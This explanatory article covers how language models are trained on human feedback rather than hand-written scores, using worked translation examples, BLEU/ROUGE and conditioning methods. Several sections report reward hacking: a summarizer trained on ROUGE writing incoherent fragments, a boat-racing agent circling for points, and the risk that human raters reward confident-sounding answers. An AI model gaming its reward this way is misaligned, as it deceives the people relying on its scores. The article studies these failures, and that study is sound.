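# Training language models on human feedback instead of hand-written rewards

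## What does it mean to train a language model on human feedback?

Training a language model on human feedback means adjusting the model to make it more likely to produce outputs that people judge to be good. The judgement may be a star rating, a choice between two answers, a correction, a written comment, or a reaction from which developers infer approval. Researchers in machine translation and dialogue used such judgements to train neural text generators in the 2010s. Developers of large language models now use a descendant of that work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to build chat assistants.

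People use feedback because they can often recognise quality without being able to define it. Someone who reads German and English can usually tell within seconds whether a translation is good, but nobody has a formula that can do this for every sentence. Training needs some formula because it consists of making a number larger or smaller.

One sentence can serve as the example throughout. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which Facebook invited users to rate a translation of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" from one to five stars. The English on the screen is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital". Suppose that a professional translator wrote that English version, and that a translation model could produce three others:

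- "Severe thunderstorm above the capital", which is accurate but uses different words;
- "Light thunderstorm over the capital", which reads well and gets the weather wrong;
- "Heavy weather over the head city", which renders the two halves of *Hauptstadt* literally and makes little sense.

### The model and its usual training

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens. A translation model computes these probabilities from both the source sentence and the translation so far. To generate text, the program picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most probable one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

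The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the German sentence, $y$ is the English one, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in $y$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that position. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training changes. For example, leaving out the end marker, a model might assign a probability of 0.1 to "Light" as the first word, then 0.6 to "thunderstorm", 0.7 to "over", 0.9 to "the" and 0.8 to "capital". The probability of the "Light" translation is the product of these, about 0.03.

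The usual way to set the parameters is maximum-likelihood training. People collect source sentences together with references, a reference being a translation, summary or reply that a person wrote and that serves as the standard of comparison. Training then makes the references as probable as possible. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, state the goal as a sum to maximise; with a minus sign in front it becomes a loss, a number to push down:

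$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} \log p_\theta\left(y_t^{(s)} \mid y_{<t}^{(s)}, x^{(s)}\right)$$

The outer sum runs over the $S$ sentence pairs, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of each reference. A reference token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one at 0.3 adds 1.2, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Every term changes smoothly with the parameters, so a computer can calculate how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each parameter (the derivative) and then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

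In the example, a step of this kind raises the probability of "Heavy" as the first word. Since the probabilities must add up to one, those of other first words fall, including both "Severe" and "Light". The loss doesn't distinguish good alternatives to the reference from bad ones, because it includes only one human-written text and no human judgments of other texts the model might write.

### Rewards, policies and reinforcement learning

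Such an opinion can take the form of a reward function, a rule that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. For example, a bilingual reader might reward the "Severe" translation with five stars, the "Light" one with two and the "head city" one with one. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trying actions and scoring the results. An agent in a given state takes an action and receives a reward, and the aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, applies this to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.

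Suppose for simplicity that the model can produce only the three translations, with probabilities of 0.3 for "Severe", 0.5 for "Light" and 0.2 for "head city". Its average reward is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.7 stars. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average rises to 3.7. The reader only had to rate the model's translations, without writing any.

A finer-grained option is to treat each token as an action, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) do in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their reward also arrives only when the text is complete, which makes it hard to tell which words deserve credit or blame. In "Light thunderstorm over the capital", only the first word is wrong, but a two-star rating for the sentence applies equally to the other four. *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021)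 criticises the basic method for this, because every word in a sampled sentence gets the same reward, although a bad translation often goes wrong in only a few positions. The blame should eventually settle on the words at fault, because "thunderstorm" will also appear in translations that score well, but this takes a lot of scores.

### Scores that a program can compute

A program can provide the reward instead of a person by comparing the output with a reference, if one exists. Two scores of this type are common in research on text generation.

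BLEU is the standard automatic metric for translation. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes its central idea as measuring how close an output is to a professional human translation, called a reference. BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in a reference, for lengths one to four, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference, so "the the the the the" gains nothing by repetition. A brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the references.

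In "Light thunderstorm over the capital", four of the five single words match the reference, as do three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two runs of four. The product of these fractions is 0.2, and its fourth root is 0.67. The translation is the same length as the reference, so its BLEU score is also 0.67. The "Severe" translation has no run of three words in common with the reference, so its fractions for runs of three and four are zero, and its score is zero too.

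Papineni and his co-authors pooled their counts over a whole test collection, where zeros rarely matter. Training needs a score for each sentence, so researchers commonly add one to the counts to avoid zeros, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

ROUGE is the counterpart of BLEU for summaries. In 2004, Lin's *ROUGE* defined its basic form as n-gram recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. BLEU instead measures how much of the output the references support. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed.

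| Output | Reader's stars (invented) | BLEU | BLEU, one added to counts of runs of two or more | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe thunderstorm above the capital" | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| "Light thunderstorm over the capital" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Heavy weather over the head city" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both scores rank the wrong weather report first. The example is contrived, with only one short sentence and one reference, and BLEU allows several references because translators choose different words. If a second reference read "Severe thunderstorm above the capital", the output with that wording would score a perfect 1. Still, the table shows that both scores measure how closely an output resembles something a person wrote, so they indicate quality only to the extent that resemblance and quality are correlated.

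### Why nobody can differentiate through a verdict

Maximum-likelihood training works because every step from the parameters to the loss is a smooth calculation. A reader's star rating can't be put straight into the loss and trained on in the same way, because no such calculation connects the parameters to the rating.

Part of the trouble is that the model's probabilities shift gradually as its parameters change, but its words do not. A tiny change to a parameter either leaves the output at "Light thunderstorm over the capital" or changes the first word. There is no sentence halfway between "Light" and "Heavy" for anyone to rate, so the star rating stays the same and then jumps. BLEU behaves the same way even though it has an explicit formula, and Ranzato and colleagues list this among the reasons it is hard to train on directly. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017)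 also gives this as a reason to use reinforcement learning with BLEU and ROUGE.

Human ratings pose a difficulty that BLEU doesn't, because there is no formula to differentiate. When a reader gives an output two stars, the only way to find out how they would rate a different output is to ask them to rate it.

Reinforcement learning gets round this by treating the score as a plain number and differentiating the model's probability of producing the output, which is still smooth. Policy-gradient methods sample outputs and raise the probability of those that score above average. Many later systems add a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output, and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from the initial model.

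### The forms that feedback takes

Star ratings are only one kind of human feedback. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback in text generation, defines human feedback broadly, as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a response to them. The survey acknowledges that this is a simplification, because two people may respond differently to the same output.

A rating is a score on a fixed scale for one output, such as two stars, or a plain "good" or "bad". It is easy to use in training because it is already a number, but different raters may not mean the same thing by the same rating. Papineni and colleagues ask whether a 4 on a five-point scale equals a 6 on a seven-point scale, but don't answer. Ratings can also be too coarse to separate outputs of similar quality.

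With a pairwise preference, the person sees two outputs and picks the better one, say "Severe" over "Light". This requires no scale, and the survey finds that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. However, the choice doesn't show how much better one output is than the other. If a reader prefers "Severe" to "Light" and "Light" to "head city", we can't tell which gap is wider, or whether any of the three is good enough to publish.

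A correction gives much more information. Someone who strikes out "Light" and writes "Heavy" shows where the mistake was and what belongs there, and also produces a new reference. Kreutzer and colleagues note that references and corrected translations require professional expertise, while lay users can supply weaker feedback. Professional evaluators sometimes mark each faulty passage with the type and severity of the error instead of correcting it.

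Comments are even more informative in one way, because they can give a reason ("the storm was violent, not light"). They are also the hardest form of feedback to use, because a person or program must first turn the criticism into a number or a corrected text.

Lastly, developers can infer approval from what people do. Kreutzer and colleagues imagine drawing feedback from how users interact with translated content on a web page. Such signals cost almost nothing to collect, but they are easy to misread. For example, a reader may open the German original because they distrust the English translation or because they are learning German.

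### Bandit feedback

The forms that are cheapest to collect score only the output the model produced, a limitation that shaped much of the early research. In translation, for example, the model receives a sentence, shows one translation and gets back one score. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm finds out what that arm paid and nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied the idea to translation with a learner that receives the score of its own output and never a correct translation.

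A two-star rating for the translation "Light thunderstorm over the capital" doesn't show which word was wrong, what the right word was, or how any other translation would have scored. A reference translation gives much more information, because a program can use it to score any number of outputs. To quantify the difference, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000, a sentence of twenty tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible translations, of which the learner can test only one.

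The model therefore has to try translations other than its most probable one. If it always shows the "Light" translation because that is its most probable output, nobody rates the "Severe" one, and the feedback can't show that a better translation was available. But trying less probable translations means showing people many bad ones. So researchers usually start with a model that maximum-likelihood training has already made decent, so that the translations it tries are still plausible English.

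Developers accept a signal with so little information because it is easy to collect. Rating a translation takes a bilingual reader much less time than writing one, and a platform such as Facebook can gather ratings from its users without paying for them. However, the reader's two stars are only a judgment of something the model has already written. They don't provide a text to copy or a rule to compute, so developers still have to decide what the loss should contain when nobody can write down the goal.

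## Why not write the reward by hand, or simply copy good examples?

Developers have two ways to train a model without asking anyone for a verdict. They can write a reward function, such as BLEU, and train the model to score well on it, or they can collect texts that people wrote and train the model to copy them. The case for human feedback is that both options fall short in ways that a person's judgement can make up for. It rests on four claims:

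- formulas for text quality miss much of what readers care about;
- training a model on such a formula makes its faults matter more;
- copying examples has limits of its own;
- people can often judge an output more easily than they can write a rule or an example.

Researchers at OpenAI, led by Daniel Ziegler in 2019 and Nisan Stiennon in 2020, gave much the same reasons when they applied human feedback to larger language models. The evidence for the four claims is uneven, and researchers often take the claim about judging for granted.

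### Written scores can favour the opposite meaning

Suppose that a hospital needs a translation of a doctor's instruction, and that the reference reads "The patient must not take the tablets". One system produces "The patient must take the tablets". Another produces "Do not give the patient these pills". Anyone who knows what the doctor meant can see which of the two is dangerous, but the overlap scores favour it:

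| | "The patient must take the tablets" | "Do not give the patient these pills" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 6 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Word pairs found in the reference | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of four | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| BLEU, one added to counts of runs of two or more | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The dangerous version gets twice the BLEU score of the sound one, even after a brevity penalty for being one word shorter than the reference. These formulas treat "not" as one word in seven, so leaving it out lowers the score less than using a few synonyms does.

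Adding more references, as in the thunderstorm example, could raise the correct translation's score. But the wrong translation would lose no matches, because all six of its words would still be in the original reference.

Another remedy is a special rule, such as a penalty for any output that lacks a "not" when the reference has one. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, give examples that show how hard such a rule would be to write. They studied systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation. The best Turkish–English system in 2018 dropped a negation. In the reference, people who can't take heat from voters are advised not to run for public office, but in the output they are told "you're a candidate for state duty". A rule about "not" might catch that error. But the best system translated a Finnish sentence as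 "The last judgment is not the reason" when the reference was "The reason is not the Last Judgment". The output contains "not" and matches all seven words of the reference and five of its six word pairs, but it makes a different claim.

The rule would also penalize good translations. Hossain and colleagues point out that a Spanish sentence with a negation can be translated as either "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or "The thief only worried when the police arrived". Both are correct, but only the first contains "not".

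Mistakes with negation are common enough to matter, at least for some languages. Between 9.6% and 20% of the source sentences in these competitions contained negation. Human raters gave the best Lithuanian–English system an average normalised score of 0.234 over all sentences, but only 0.093 over those with negation. But the best systems translating from Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh scored higher on sentences with negation than on those without.

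Newer metrics replace word counting with a neural network. BLEURT, for example, is a language model trained to predict human ratings of a text, given a reference. This should help with synonyms, but Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that these metrics are insensitive to negation too, because the underlying language models underestimate how much a negation changes the meaning. They built a dataset of negated sentences and trained BLEURT further on it, which made it far better on negation and no worse on other kinds of error. So developers can fix a particular fault in a metric, but only after someone notices it.

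BLEU is still useful for its original purpose of comparing translation systems. Over thousands of sentences, a system that translates well will usually share more words with the references than one that translates badly, and an occasional missing "not" hardly affects the total. Training needs scores that are more reliable for individual sentences, because it uses them to decide which outputs to make more likely.

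### What happens when a model trains on the score

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This could easily happen with overlap scores. When a model has only learned to copy references, its better translations tend to have more overlap, because a translation with the right meaning usually shares many of the translator's words. Once overlap is the goal, training reinforces anything that increases it, whether or not the translation improves. Goodhart's law is an adage and can't be used to predict how soon the damage starts or how bad it gets, but several experiments from 2015 to 2017 give a better idea.

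Ranzato and colleagues showed that a neural text generator could learn from BLEU or ROUGE-2. Policy-gradient training failed when it started from a random model, because random strings of words almost never get a useful score. Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. It then uses the policy gradient to train the last two or three words of each sentence, while maximum likelihood still trains the earlier words. The portion trained with the policy gradient grows by a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

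MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU on German–English translations of TED talks from 17.7 to 20.7 (both on a 100-point scale). However, the headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored only 5.8 on BLEU, while the ordinary model scored 8.2. Both scores count word sequences shared with the same references, so we'd expect a real improvement in the headlines to raise both. Training on BLEU did raise both. Ranzato and colleagues compared the systems only by automatic scores, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred the new headlines.

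Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, did ask people. Minimum risk training gives each candidate translation a loss, such as its BLEU score with a minus sign in front, and lowers the average loss under the model's own probabilities:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})} p_\theta\left(y \mid x^{(s)}\right) \Delta\left(y, y^{(s)}\right)$$

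Here $x^{(s)}$ is a source sentence, $y^{(s)}$ is its reference translation, $\mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})$ is the set of possible translations, and $\Delta$ is the loss. There are too many possible translations to list, so the program samples up to 100 from the model, adds the reference, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. As with policy gradients, training doesn't require differentiating $\Delta$.

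The tablet example shows how this can go wrong with a bad score. Suppose a model gives the reference wording a probability of 0.2, the dangerous version 0.3 and the sound paraphrase 0.5. With the BLEU scores from the table, the risk is −(0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about −0.48. Moving 0.3 of the probability from the paraphrase to the dangerous version lowers the risk to −0.55. The model has improved by the measure used in training, but it is now twice as likely to tell the patient to take the tablets. A model that always produced the reference would have an even lower risk of −1, but no model does this for every sentence, and when it doesn't, a bad near-copy can score higher than a good paraphrase.

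On Chinese–English translation, Shen and colleagues used minimum risk training to gain up to 7.2 BLEU points over maximum likelihood. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred minimum risk training for about 54% of the sentences and maximum likelihood for about 23%, and rated the rest equal. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that training on a crude score can improve real quality, at least when the starting model is weak enough that more overlap with the reference usually means a better translation. Including the reference among the candidates probably helped too, because the model was still trained partly to imitate it.

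The choice of score made a big difference, however. Shen and colleagues also trained on translation edit rate, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference. The edit rate improved from 60.9 to 53.8 on their validation data (lower is better), but NIST, another overlap score, fell from 8.3 to 6.0.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) started from a much stronger model, a translator trained by maximum likelihood on 36 million English–French sentence pairs. Google then refined it by reinforcement learning, mixed with a little maximum likelihood. The reward was GLEU, which is the smaller of two numbers, the share of the output's word runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's word runs that match the output. GLEU would do no better on the tablets, scoring the dangerous version 0.55 and the sound one 0.18.

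Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight such models from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. They gave the system an average of 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after, and gave the human reference translations 4.82.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.8 BLEU points may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what the raters care about. The experiment doesn't show which of them apply. Still, Google's researchers doubted that reinforcement learning had improved anything except the score, and they left it out of their experiments on the company's production data.

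BLEU can also fall when people find the translations better in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT as the reward, and BLEU fell from 30.2 to 28.9 on German–English and from 28.8 to 20.8 on Japanese–English, a drop that would normally make a developer reject the model. Yet crowd workers who compared the translations found that less of the meaning was missing, although their judgments of adequacy were uneven. BLEURT is learned from human ratings, so this result favours learning the reward from people, but it doesn't show that a learned metric is safe to train on. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training to analyse metrics, since a model that trains hard on a metric tends to find outputs that the metric scores too highly.

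The harm was clearest in summaries of news stories. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Romain Paulus and two colleagues at Salesforce trained a model on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles paired with summaries. They first trained it with maximum likelihood, then continued training one version on ROUGE-L alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and maximum likelihood. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary without knowing which model had written it.

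| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability, out of 10 | Relevance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote by far the worst summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well but becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the maximum-likelihood model's more readable summary scored 41.6. The fragments contain words and phrases that may appear in a reference summary, and ROUGE doesn't penalize broken grammar. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

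The mixture in the last row did better with readers than maximum likelihood alone. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that a model trained on ROUGE alone may lose what it learned about language from maximum likelihood. If so, the mixture worked because the examples kept the model writing proper sentences while the score pushed it towards the right content. That would narrow the case against written scores, since a crude score can help when combined with examples and does the most damage when used alone.

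### A faulty reward in a boat race

Hand-written rewards go wrong outside language too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward getting round the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced.

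The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

A person watching the boat would see the problem almost immediately. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, though the post doesn't report testing this.

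The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better formula might have worked as well. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, the agent must gain points for moving to a better position and lose them for moving back, so a boat that goes round in a circle earns nothing overall. A game designer can write such a rule for a race, because a program can check the boat's position and whether it has finished. A program can also check some language tasks, such as sums with known answers. But nobody has a comparable measure of how far a half-written summary is from being a good one.

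### The limits of copying examples

Maximum likelihood uses no written score that a model could exploit, but one problem is that its loss treats all departures from the reference alike, as with "Severe" and "Light" in the thunderstorm example. If the reference continues "The patient must" with "not", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is the same whether the other half is on "never", which would keep the patient safe, or on "take", which would not. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* argues that maximum likelihood also doesn't encourage the model to rank one incorrect sentence above another, because the model never sees incorrect sentences during training.

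A large dataset reduces this problem. In other references, translators will have written "never" and "pills" in similar places, so the model can learn which alternatives are plausible. But it learns this only indirectly, and it can learn to imitate the style of a good text without getting the content right. For example, the maximum-likelihood summary of the story about Button states that he "has been in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013", but according to the reference, Formula 1 will make its debut there next season.

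A model trained to copy examples also never practises recovering from its own mistakes. During training it always predicts the next word after a correct beginning taken from the reference text, but when it generates text, it has to continue from whatever it has written so far. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias, and warn that an early mistake can lead to more and more errors.

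A method called Data as Demonstrator addresses exposure bias without a reward. During training, it sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but still uses the next word of the reference as the target. That target can be wrong when the model's output and the reference no longer line up word for word. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the target is a second "walk". Even so, the method raised BLEU on the TED talks from 17.7 to 20.1, compared with 20.7 for MIXER. Much of MIXER's advantage over maximum likelihood on that task may therefore have come from training on its own outputs, with the BLEU reward adding only a little. On headlines, however, Data as Demonstrator lowered ROUGE-2 slightly, while MIXER raised it by three points.

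The last difficulty is getting the examples. Nguyen and colleagues point out that references are expensive, but how much this matters depends on the task. Google had 36 million English–French sentence pairs from a public dataset, and its own collections were hundreds of times larger or more. A less common pair of languages, or a specialised subject, may have very few. In conversation, a suitable example may not exist, since nobody has written a reply to this user at this point in this chat.

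Copying examples also limits how good a model can get, because perfect imitation would reproduce their flaws. Google's raters gave the human translations 4.82 out of 6, so a model that matched them would still have had room for improvement. A judge can prefer an output that is better than anything in the training data.

Still, imitation alone can come close to human quality. When Google tested its translation system on production data without reinforcement learning, raters gave it 5.43 for English–Spanish and 4.59 for English–Chinese, compared with 5.50 and 4.99 for human translators. The test sentences were isolated and fairly simple, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, and Google left harder material for later. All of these systems learned from examples before any reward was used, and human feedback is best seen as an addition to imitation for the things that examples don't teach well.

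### Is judging really easier than writing?

The case for human feedback depends on people finding it easier to judge a text than to write one. Judging is almost certainly easier than writing a rule, since people only have to react to the output in front of them, while a rule has to cover every output the model might produce.

It is less clear that judging is easier than writing an example, because that depends on whether the judge can see what is wrong without redoing the work. Any reader can spot broken sentences, repetition or an unanswered question. A reader who knows both languages can also spot a bad translation. Somebody who speaks only English would find nothing wrong with "The patient must take the tablets", even if the original said "must not". They could only rate how it reads, so a model trained on their ratings would learn to be fluent but not necessarily accurate.

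*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* notes that even raters fluent in both languages didn't always understand a sentence well enough to translate it as well as possible or to rate a translation accurately. Their scores for the human translations also varied widely, perhaps because the sentences were ambiguous or because the raters used the scale differently. Hossain and colleagues describe a common way to reduce differences in how raters use the scale, which is to adjust each rater's scores for their average and spread. This makes scores from strict and lenient raters easier to compare, but it doesn't correct errors that raters make because they don't understand a sentence.

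Summaries of long texts are harder to judge. To check whether a summary of a 300-page report leaves out anything important, a judge has to read the report, which is much of the work of summarising it. A judge who hasn't read it can still say which of two summaries is clearer, but not which is more faithful. Judges can also be misled by an answer that sounds confident, and training on their verdicts may then reward sounding confident. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with human judgement as the measure.

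Even when judging is easier, correcting the output may be a better use of someone's time, because a correction carries more information than a rating. In the short sentence about the tablets, a bilingual nurse could type the missing "not" about as quickly as she could pick a star rating. Judging saves the most effort when the output is long or takes skill to produce, but a reader who couldn't have written it can still see its main faults.

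## How does a human judgement become a training loss?

Developers can turn human judgements into a training loss in several ways. They can train the model to imitate outputs that people approved of, predict what people will think of an output, or write outputs that match a given verdict. They can also use people's scores directly in reinforcement learning, train a reward model to supply the scores, or compute the loss directly from people's choices between outputs.

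The thunderstorm headline is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a translation model can produce only three translations, and that a reader scores each of them from 0 to 2:

| Translation | Probability before training | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy weather over the head city" | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Light thunderstorm over the capital" | 0.3 | 1 |
| "Severe thunderstorm above the capital" | 0.1 | 2 |

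The model's average score is 0.5. In the formulas below, $x$ is the source sentence or prompt, $y$ is an output, $p_\theta$ is the policy, and $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before feedback training. Every $L$ is a loss, so training minimizes it.

### Imitating what people approve

The simplest method is to collect the model's own outputs, keep the set $D^+$ that people liked, and treat them as if they were references:

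$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D^+} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning a model on outputs that people rated well is maximum-likelihood training on different data, so developers can reuse their existing code. A thumbs up or down is enough feedback. According to *Bridging the Gap*, OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that had received the highest possible rating.

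The method throws away everything people said about the other outputs. To see why this matters, we need to know how a training step changes the probabilities. A model first computes a raw number for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Real models have logits for tokens, but with only three possible translations we can treat each translation as having its own logit. If developers keep only the "Severe" translation, a training step moves the three logits in proportion to −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. The logit for "Light" falls, and that translation becomes less likely relative to "Severe", even though the reader scored it above the model's average. If developers keep "Light" as well, the loss treats a wrong weather report and a correct one as equally good.

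Developers can also imitate improved versions of outputs that people criticised. For example, a language model that follows instructions can use the comment "the storm was violent, not light" to rewrite the translation. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues did this for summaries. They collected written comments on a model's summaries, then gave the model the input, its earlier summary and the comment, and asked for several rewrites. They kept the rewrites with the highest similarity scores and trained on them. If $y'$ is the chosen rewrite, the loss is

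$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The comment doesn't appear in this formula, because the aim is for the model to write the better version without needing the comment.

Each comment is about one output, so people have to write new ones as the model changes. The method also relies on the model interpreting the comment correctly. If a rewrite fixes the weather but gets the city wrong, and the selection step doesn't filter it out, training will teach the model the new mistake.

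### Predicting the judgement

Another option is to train the model to predict the feedback $f$ that a person gave:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(f \mid x, y)$$

Here the model reads the German sentence and a translation, and learns to predict the star rating or the comment. This works with any feedback that can be written down, and it uses bad outputs as well as good ones. Some of the first researchers to try it worked on dialogue.

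The drawback is that a model can predict a judgement without acting on it. It could learn that readers always reject the "head city" translation and still produce it 60% of the time. Its writing can improve only indirectly, through the parameters that prediction and writing share. Developers can benefit more directly by generating several outputs and discarding those for which the model predicts bad feedback.

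The model can also learn to predict the output and the feedback together. By the rules of probability, this loss has two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(y, f \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(f \mid x, y) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last term is ordinary imitation of every output in the data, including the bad ones. *Bridging the Gap* prints this term with a plus sign. That must be a mistake, because minimising the term would then make every output less likely, regardless of how people judged it.

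### Asking for a good output

Developers can avoid this problem by putting the feedback into the model's input:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, f)$$

During training, the model is given good outputs labelled "good" and bad outputs labelled "bad", and learns to produce each kind when given its label. When people use the model, the developers always supply the "good" label. The model can then learn from bad outputs without imitating them by default.

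However, a model asked for a good output may not give the best one. Suppose that readers call the "Severe" translation good every time, the "Light" one half the time, and the "head city" one never. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned this perfectly produces each output in proportion to its original probability times its chance of being called good. That gives 0.3 × 0.5 for "Light" and 0.1 × 1 for "Severe", or 60% and 40% of outputs. Both are more likely than before, but "Light", the wrong weather report, is still the most likely because the original model wrote it three times as often as "Severe". Finer labels would help if there are enough examples with the top label to learn from.

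Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad and a good answer into the same training text. A typical example contains a question, the word "Bad" followed by a poor answer, and the word "Good" followed by a better one. The model therefore learns to write the better answer with the poor one in its context. The loss covers only the answer tokens, not the feedback phrases. Because the two answers are often similar, the model could get a low loss by copying most of the first one, so they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. They generated the feedback phrases from templates, using people's ratings, but the format could also take free-form comments.

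The researchers tested Chain of Hindsight on open models such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For summarization, 75 hired readers compared its summaries with those from the researchers' own version of RLHF. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, the readers preferred Chain of Hindsight 45% of the time and RLHF 31% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Chain of Hindsight also beat plain conditioning on a label, by 42% to 30%. This is good evidence that conditioning can compete with reinforcement learning at this scale, but weaker evidence about how it compares with the best versions of RLHF, since RLHF is hard to tune and other teams might have implemented it better.

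*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied conditioning much earlier in training. Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge collection of text and use feedback only afterwards. Korbak's team instead scored every sentence or line of the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens, and tried to reduce offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code.

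They also compared conditioning with other ways of using the scores:

- filtering, which drops documents with low scores;
- unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of the tokens in bad ones;
- reward weighting, which multiplies each segment's contribution to the loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score and $\beta$ is a setting that developers choose.

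Conditioning gave the best overall balance. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Filtering also worked well, but it damaged general ability the most on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training did well only on toxicity, and reward weighting did poorly on all three tasks. Markers also worked better when used from the beginning of training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half.

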